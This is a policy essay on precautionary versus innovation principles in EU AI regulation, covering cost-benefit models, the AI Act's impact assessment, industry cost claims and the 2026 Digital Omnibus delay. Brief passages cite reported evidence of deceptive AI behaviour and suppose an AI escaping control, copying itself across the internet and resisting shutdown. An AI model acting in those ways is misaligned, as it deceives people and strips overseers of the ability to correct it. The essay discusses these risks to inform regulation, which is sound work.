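In 2018 the European Commission said that it would apply the innovation principle to any new rules needed for AI, and in 2019 it explained that it would consider the effect on innovation whenever it developed a new initiative. It has since added guidance on innovation to its manual for impact assessments and supported regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision.

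Opponents think that corporate lobbyists devised the innovation principle to neutralise precaution. Whether it could do so depends on how we read "assess and address". Assessing the impact on innovation means counting the cost of mistakenly restricting something that would have been harmless. The Communication already asks officials to count the costs of acting, so this reading adds little except emphasis. But "address" could also mean that officials must remove any obstacle to innovation, however much harm the obstacle prevents. That would repeat the fault Sunstein finds in the strong version of precaution, except that innovation would take precedence.

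ITIF's own version starts from the claim that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, and concludes that governments should make way for them and add guardrails where necessary. The claim may well be true, but people invoke precaution for the innovations they think are exceptions, and the claim doesn't establish whether advanced AI is one of them.

Critics charge that precaution paralyses decisions. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, this criticism applies especially when senior decision-makers use the principle to answer yes or no. Sandboxes offer an option in between, since regulators can learn about a product through a trial before deciding. They work well for a credit-scoring program, whose mistakes during a trial affect a limited number of people, but would be much less useful for a system that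 might escape the trial.

### The case for precautionary AI rules

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors in Hong Kong, argue that international law obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely mainly on the Rio Declaration's threshold of "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Extinction would be both serious and irreversible, so the dispute is about whether AI poses a threat of it.

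Druzin and colleagues point to alarm among leading AI researchers. In a 2022 survey, over a third of respondents believed AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues concede that most experts who give such warnings don't think extinction is highly probable, and that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists at all.

Under EU law, a survey of researchers would be a weak starting point for justifying a precautionary measure, because it records only what they believe, and such a measure can't rest on a purely hypothetical risk. But officials may rely on a reputable minority of scientists, and the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has taken the same view in disputes over hormones and asbestos.

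The evidence has also grown since the survey. In July 2026, a UN scientific panel on AI released its preliminary report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior". Such evidence falls far short of showing that AI would cause extinction, but it makes the risk harder to dismiss as purely hypothetical.

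Druzin and colleagues also argue that conclusive proof may come too late. They quote the ambassador of Vanuatu, who told climate negotiators in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They think AI leaves even less room for error than climate change, because there may be only one chance to get it right. A system that had escaped human control might copy itself across the internet or resist being switched off, leaving people unable to correct their mistake.

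The best reply to McGinnis is the UN panel's warning that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Waiting for more knowledge makes sense if the knowledge arrives before the harm does and governments can still act on it. Both conditions usually hold for a food additive, which a regulator can withdraw when better data come in, but the panel thinks they may not hold for AI.

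Some supporters want much stronger measures than others. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "instead of waiting for another warning shot". This phrase slightly weakens the argument that proof will come too late, because if there have already been warning shots, some evidence arrives before a catastrophe and the problem is that governments don't respond to it.

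In November 2026, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers proposed a more graded approach in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They suggest that lower-risk uses of AI may progress faster, while high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses need stronger testing and human oversight. They also call safety and security "absolute prerequisites", which is hard to reconcile with the proportionate approach they recommend, because an absolute condition can't be weighed against anything else.

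### Costs and probabilities

Druzin and colleagues answer the objection about costs by distinguishing cost-effectiveness from cost-benefit analysis. A cost-effective measure achieves a given goal at the lowest cost, whereas cost-benefit analysis also assesses whether the goal is worth that cost. The Rio Declaration mentions only cost-effective measures, so they conclude that states don't have to show that the benefits of an AI rule exceed its costs.

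Cost-effectiveness analysis does differ from cost-benefit analysis, but it can't by itself tell us how far to reduce a risk. Stopping all AI research, for example, might be the cheapest way to bring the risk of extinction close to zero, but we would still have to decide whether to aim that low. Those who rely on the distinction quote the Commission's Communication on the precautionary principle, which says that examining costs and benefits "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". They leave out what follows, where the Commission asks officials to include such an analysis when it is appropriate and possible.

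Druzin and colleagues also rely on Sunstein's exception for catastrophes to which people can't assign probabilities. Critics of AI regulation who cite Sunstein often overlook this exception. But Druzin and colleagues also report that some researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. If we take those estimates seriously, the exception doesn't apply. They could reply that the estimates are guesses and vary too widely to count as probabilities, but then the estimates are weak evidence that the threat is real.

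They may not need the exception. Suppose a rule lowered the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. With about eight billion people alive, it would save 800,000 lives on average, which would justify it even if it were very expensive and we ignored future generations. But it is hard to know whether any particular rule would reduce the risk by that much, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't help us find out.

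McGinnis makes a similar mistake when he compares the risk with the benefits of AI as a whole, rather than only the benefits that a rule would prevent or delay. If governments required safety tests for the most powerful models, farmers could presumably still get their rainfall forecasts. To use the comparison properly, each side would have to estimate what a specific rule changes.

Section 6.3.4 calls for comparing the "most likely" consequences of action and inaction. That wording is a problem for people who fear a catastrophe, because the comparison would leave out extinction if its chance were 5%. Majone objected to the phrase to criticize precaution, but in this debate his objection helps people who want more precaution.

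### Which version the critics attack

ITIF defines the precautionary principle as the idea that those who propose a technology must prove it harmless, and that governments should otherwise limit its use. AEI's *Regulating AI*, an interview with the researcher Bronwyn Howell, defines it as allowing a technology only if it is guaranteed to do no harm, or releasing it under tight restrictions after testing. Both definitions are close to the strong version, which the Commission did not adopt as a general rule.

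Rosner and Bakir, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, accuse some policymakers in Britain and the United States of equating precaution with Luddism. ITIF's report gives this complaint some support. It defines precaution by the burden of proof, but also applies the term to policies that treat AI as too dangerous without strict regulation. A regulator can impose strict rules without requiring proof that AI is harmless, so an argument against requiring that proof doesn't apply to all such rules.

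Some supporters do defend the strong version, though the Commission does not. Druzin and colleagues think it logical to put the burden of proof on AI developers, who should know most about their products. They say that governments should not authorise an AI product until its potential adverse effects are "fully understood", including any threat to human existence. They admit that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. Even with that support, the rule could keep almost every new AI product off the market, because nobody fully understands the effects of a new technology before people use it. The critics are right to attack the strong version for this reason.

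### Two meanings of "inaction"

In the Communication, "inaction" means that the authorities adopt no measure, but in much of the critics' writing it means that people don't adopt AI.

In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Williamson cites a study that found that an eight-week delay in breast cancer surgery raises the risk of death by 17%, and a twelve-week delay by 26%. He argues from this that delaying safety improvements from AI will lead to deaths. The study measured the effect of waiting for surgery, so to apply it to regulation we would also need to know that AI shortens the wait and that a rule keeps hospitals from using it.

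Suppose a regulator keeps a useful AI system out of hospitals for a year, and patients die as a result. Under the Communication, those deaths are a cost of action because the regulator acted, but Williamson would call them a cost of inaction because the hospitals went without the system. Someone who combined the two accounts could count the same deaths twice. The label also matters because, under Section 6.2, the consequences of inaction can trigger a precautionary measure. An official who read the deaths as a cost of inaction would then have a reason to restrict the system that could have prevented them.

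Supporters of regulation usually use "inaction" as the Communication does, to mean not regulating. Anticoruptie.md's *The Wrong Pause* (2025), written as the Commission prepared to delay parts of the EU's AI rules, warns that every month of delay means more biased hiring algorithms and more discriminatory credit systems. Officials would have to weigh these costs of inaction against whatever companies and their customers save by the delay.

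Some recent writing about Europe discusses a third kind of inaction, the failure to build AI. In a July 2026 column, a Semafor columnist notes that Europe has only one company near the frontier, Mistral, and a fraction of America's computing capacity. He had worked on a project that warned of Europe becoming an economic backwater, and he adds that his co-authors think far worse outcomes are possible. In Noema's *AI Acceleration Vs. Precaution*, the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton puts part of the blame on regulation, arguing that Europe's habit of regulating first has made it more dependent on others. But expensive energy or a shortage of investment could also hold European companies back, and the losses they cause would remain if the EU repealed its AI rules.

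*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) warns of both kinds of loss, arguing that Europe is fully exposed to the dangers of AI, including loss of control, but only to a small share of its opportunities. Philippe Aghion is one of the three Nobel laureates whose work on growth Williamson cites against the precautionary principle. He evidently thinks welcoming new technology is compatible with preparing for the harm it could do.

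## Testing the comparison on the EU's AI Act

Opponents and supporters of precautionary AI rules could agree on how to compare costs and still disagree about what to do, because they use different numbers. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), the economist Kim Kaivanto works out which numbers determine the result.

### When to restrict

A regulator can make two mistakes. Mistaken restriction keeps out something harmless, and mistaken permission lets in something harmful. Kaivanto borrows a model from signal detection, the theory of how to tell a faint signal from noise. On this model, the regulator should restrict a product when

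P(evidence if harmful) / P(evidence if harmless) > [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [extra cost of mistaken restriction / extra cost of mistaken permission]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence points to harm. It equals 1 if the evidence is equally likely whether or not there is harm. The probabilities on the right are the regulator's estimates before seeing the evidence. The extra cost of a mistake is its cost minus the cost of the right decision in the same circumstances.

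Suppose that mistaken permission costs 100 times as much as mistaken restriction. To take a purely illustrative case, let the costs be 100 and 1:

| Chance of harm | Expected loss from permitting | Expected loss from restricting | Likelihood ratio needed to restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | about 1 | about 10 |

Without new evidence the likelihood ratio is 1, so the regulator should restrict the product if the chance of harm is above a threshold of just under 1%. That means restricting it at 10% and permitting it at 0.1%, whereas a regulator who followed the minimax rule would restrict it in both cases. Two people who agree about the costs can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about the chance of harm. Druzin and McGinnis, for example, presumably agree that extinction would be terrible, but differ over whether there is enough evidence that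 AI threatens to cause it.

The costs also depend on the measure. A ban on a harmless product costs far more than a duty to keep records about it, so Kaivanto thinks we can't say whether precaution is justified until someone specifies the measure. If several measures pass the test, the regulator should choose the one with the highest net benefit.

The model requires finite costs. If health or innovation had absolute priority, one of the costs would in effect be infinite, and no evidence could change the decision. Kaivanto concludes that only the weak versions of the precautionary principle and the innovation principle are compatible. He also admits that interest groups will dispute every number in the formula.

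### When to wait

Kaivanto's model has a middle range, which he calls "wait and monitor", where new evidence could realistically change the decision. Outside that range, almost no result would change it, so the regulator may as well act now.

In the 10% case, scientists might be able to run a study whose results follow a bell curve. If the study is weak, a harmful product might score on average only half a standard deviation worse than a harmless one. Under the formula, the regulator should then permit the product only if the result is so good that even a harmless product would achieve it fewer than three times in a million, so waiting for the study is pointless. If the gap is three standard deviations, the regulator would permit about 76% of harmless products and only about 1% of harmful ones, so the study is worth having.

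Distrust of science therefore polarises people. Someone who thinks studies of AI risk are worthless will decide only on prior beliefs and costs, and even a small difference in these can lead one person to want a ban and another to want no rules.

The model doesn't specify what happens to the product while the regulator waits. People may be harmed if it stays on sale, but they lose its benefits if it doesn't. Kaivanto's solution is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with few users and a time limit. The trial reduces the harm from mistaken permission while the regulator and the company learn what the product does.

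This is right about learning, but a small trial doesn't automatically improve the ratio of costs. A trial with 1% of the users also delivers about 1% of the benefits, so the ratio stays the same if harm grows in proportion to use. Sandboxes improve the ratio if supervisors can stop the harm early, or if the worst harms occur only at large scale.

Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit particular applications of general-purpose models but not the models themselves. People can use such a model for almost anything, including crimes its developer never thought of, and can combine it with other tools. Nobody can list all these uses, so nobody can estimate the cost of wrongly permitting the model or wrongly restricting it. But a regulator may not need the whole list. One sufficiently dangerous use, such as helping to make a biological weapon, sets a minimum for the cost of wrongly permitting the model.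 The harder problem is that the benefits a restriction would prevent are just as open-ended.

### What the Commission counted

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on high-risk ones such as hiring, and requires transparency for some others. In April 2021 the Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the Act (SWD(2021) 84). The assessment is the closest thing the EU has to an official comparison of action and inaction on AI.

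The assessment starts from a baseline in which the EU passes no general law on AI. In that case, the Commission expected more violations of fundamental rights, more safety risks and differing national laws. It also doubted forecasts that the EU's AI market would reach €32–66 billion in 2025, because they did not account for a possible public backlash. In June 2020, after complaints of discrimination, IBM had stopped selling facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to the police. The Commission therefore considered the costs of inaction, as the Communication requires, including a cost to the AI industry.

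The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) compares the baseline with a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, binding rules for high-risk AI and binding rules for all AI. The Commission preferred binding rules for high-risk AI, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It expected companies to spend €100–500 million on compliance by 2025, plus around €100 million on verification. Binding rules for all AI would have cost about €3 billion, plus €1–3 billion for verification.

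The €100–500 million range depends on estimates of the compliance cost per system and the share of systems that are high-risk. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000, or roughly 4–5%, for an average system that costs €170,000 to develop. But the study it had commissioned gave 17%, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*.

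The assessment's own tables suggest where the difference comes from:

| Requirement | Maximum cost per system |
|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |

These add up to €29,277, which is 17% of €170,000. The Commission left out robustness and accuracy because a competent company would pay for them anyway. It also left out human oversight because the customer bears that cost. It then cut the remaining €10,780 by about a third for work that companies already do. Leaving out robustness seems reasonable for most companies, but leaving out oversight is harder to defend, because the €5,000–8,000 a year is a cost of the law whoever pays it, and the overall total doesn't include it.

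The other estimate, that 5–15% of AI systems are high-risk, was little more than a guess, because legislators hadn't yet decided what would count as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, objected that the definition was much broader than the Commission assumed. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022), he asked the coordinators of two parliamentary committees to have Parliament's assessment unit produce a substitute assessment. If half of all systems were high-risk, the Commission's method would give a maximum of about €1.5 billion.

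The Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews draft assessments, also had doubts. It rejected the first draft in December 2020, partly because it couldn't tell whether the costs would keep small companies out of the market. The Board approved a revised draft in March 2021, but in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) it still complained that the draft didn't justify its cost figures or give their sources, and asked why they differed from the study's.

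### The missing benefits

A table of the Act's benefits, attached to that opinion, lists fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "Not quantifiable" and higher trust as "Not directly quantifiable". The Commission compared how well the options worked by giving each one between zero and three plus signs.

That comfortably meets the legal standard, since the courts accept an examination without precise figures. But the Commission's figures are not enough for Kaivanto's formula, which needs a probability of harm and a cost of mistaken permission. We can only calculate a break-even point. If compliance and verification cost €600 million a year, the Act would break even by preventing harm worth less than €1.50 per EU resident each year. This seems easy to achieve if the duties work, but the assessment has no evidence on how much harm they would prevent.

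The €600 million figure also excludes products that companies never develop. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the supporting study for calculating only compliance costs and so missing wider effects on competition, consumers and trust. The Commission discussed some of these effects without quantifying them. It accepted that developers might move investment towards unregulated uses, and that some products might no longer be profitable. Its example was recruitment software that makes money only if the developer doesn't have to prevent it from discriminating against women. In that case, it wrote, the fundamental right prevails over the lost business. That choice is defensible, but this is an easy case because the lost product is itself harmful.

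### The industry's figures

Industry groups estimate much higher costs. In March 2026 the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, published *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). The article doesn't explain the €31 billion figure or say what period it covers. The figure may come from the Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), an estimate based partly on the Commission's assessment. Bonefeld-Dahl also puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, citing one of the association's own briefings. At that rate, it would take more than nine years to reach €31 billion.

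Even €3.3 billion is more than six times the top of the Commission's range for compliance costs, and close to what the Commission expected a law covering all AI to cost. The AI market may have grown faster than the Commission assumed, or more of it may be high-risk. Without a published breakdown of the €3.3 billion, it is hard to tell.

Bonefeld-Dahl also writes that a company with 50 workers could face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. She takes the €320,000 figure from the Commission's supporting study and the €600,000 figure from the German AI Association. But €300,000 of the German figure is an annual operating cost, so she seems to count a recurring expense as an initial one.

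Her best evidence is a single case. Animals kept triggering a factory's safety barriers at night and stopping production, so the manufacturer started developing an AI camera to tell them apart from people, but gave up after looking at what the Act required. Compliance estimates miss this kind of loss. However, a camera that mistook a worker for an animal could leave a machine running when it should stop, so it isn't obvious that the product should have escaped scrutiny. She argues that existing safety law already covers such machines and that there is "no evidence of harm". That would be a good reason to avoid duplicate checks if the existing ones would catch a camera's mistakes.

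### Duties that nobody assessed

The Commission's proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that Parliament and the Council added them during negotiations. By then, ChatGPT had made such models famous. The 2021 assessment therefore doesn't cover these rules, and nobody seems to have assessed since then what they would cost or prevent.

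No rule required the legislators to assess their amendments. AmCham EU (2025), which represents American companies in Europe, complains that nothing automatically triggers an assessment when Parliament or the Council makes a major amendment. The think tank Bruegel also finds that the two institutions assess few of their amendments, and recommends that they use the same method as the Commission's original assessment.

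So the EU has the least official analysis of the Act's rules on the most powerful models, where both the possible harm and the possible benefits are largest. Kaivanto's argument explains why a full comparison would be difficult, but legislators could still have estimated the cost of specific duties, such as documenting a model or testing it for serious risks. Officials could have asked the few developers of such models what these duties would cost them.

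### Loosening the rules

Weakening a rule is also an action with costs and benefits. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act. Parliament approved it in June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The Omnibus postpones the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by 16 months to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year to August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, notes that legislators cancelled nothing already in force and added two prohibitions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced that one of these covers "nudifier" apps, which produce fake naked pictures of real people. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional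 Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) explains that, under the agreement between Parliament and the Council, AI in machinery must meet only its own sector's safety rules. Industry had asked for something similar.

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. According to a recital published by the Council of the EU, compliance was a heavier burden than expected because the standards were missing and national authorities were also behind schedule. This is a good argument about the costs of action, because companies would have had to guess what the law required. The recital also contains a promise to make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. That can hardly be true of the delay itself, since job applicants will go 16 months without any protection the duties would give them against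 biased software. If the duties gave no such protection, there would be little reason to impose them.

A proper comparison would have estimated both effects. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry and provided no robust impact assessment or public-interest consultation. EDRi opposed the changes, but RegWatchEurope, a network of national bodies that scrutinise regulation, found similar gaps in the Commission's first six simplification packages, which came before this one. It found no impact assessments, and the other documents mostly just estimated how much burden the changes would remove, which covers the benefits of loosening a rule but leaves out the costs.

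The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, regards the Commission's impact assessment rules as an expression of constitutional principles that bind the Commission. According to the environmental law group ClientEarth (2026), the Ombudsman also found that the Commission had given insufficient reasons for treating several other proposals as urgent, including one on farm policy. Those findings don't cover the Digital Omnibus. Judges would also review a challenge to the Omnibus less strictly than they reviewed BASF's challenge in the fipronil case, because the Omnibus is legislation.

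Some critics think the EU loosened the Act too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She argues that the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive and that the EU has only postponed them. EDRi wants the opposite, but a published comparison would have helped both make their case.

The delay only partly fits "wait and monitor", because the EU postponed much of the monitoring as well. High-risk duties include keeping records and watching how a system performs after sale, which would have produced evidence about both harms and costs. The deadline for each country to have a sandbox also moved back a year, to 2 August 2027. However, A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Omnibus permits more testing in real-world conditions and an EU-level sandbox with priority for smaller companies.

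### Building review into the law

In November 2025, the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel had argued in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* that a pause alone only postpones the problems of a rigid law. He wants the law to provide for collecting data on its effects, require machine-readable reports from companies, and set thresholds that trigger a revision. These thresholds could be based on the number of reported incidents or the compliance costs of small companies.

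This would improve on both the original Act and the Omnibus because it covers both kinds of mistake. Incidents suggest that something was wrongly permitted, and high costs suggest that something was wrongly restricted. It also fits the Communication, which says officials should revise a measure as knowledge grows. The EU instead changed the high-risk duties before they applied, so it had no experience of how they work.

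Thresholds would still miss a product that a company abandons, like the factory camera, unless officials also asked companies which products they had dropped. They would not help with a disaster that has no smaller incidents before it, and they depend on companies reporting incidents promptly.

### Certain benefits and speculative harms

Castro contrasts speculative concerns with concrete benefits, and so assumes that only the harms of AI are uncertain. But some harms aren't speculative. The Commission's assessment cites a report that Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that showed bias against women. Even a speculative harm can justify a restriction if it would be bad enough, as in the 10% case above.

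The benefits can be uncertain too. A hypothetical AI tutor might raise test scores by 0.25 standard deviations when a teacher directs its use, and lower them by as much when students use it alone. An average student would then score above about 60% of the class with a teacher's direction, but above only about 40% when using the tutor alone.

A rule against the tutor would then hold back the first group, and putting it in every course would lower the second group's grades. A regulator could not decide what to do from a single figure for the benefit of "AI tutoring", let alone of AI as a whole.

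Waiting and monitoring would work well for such a tutor. Schools could run trials, find out which uses work, and drop the rest. The harm in the meantime would be some disappointing grades.
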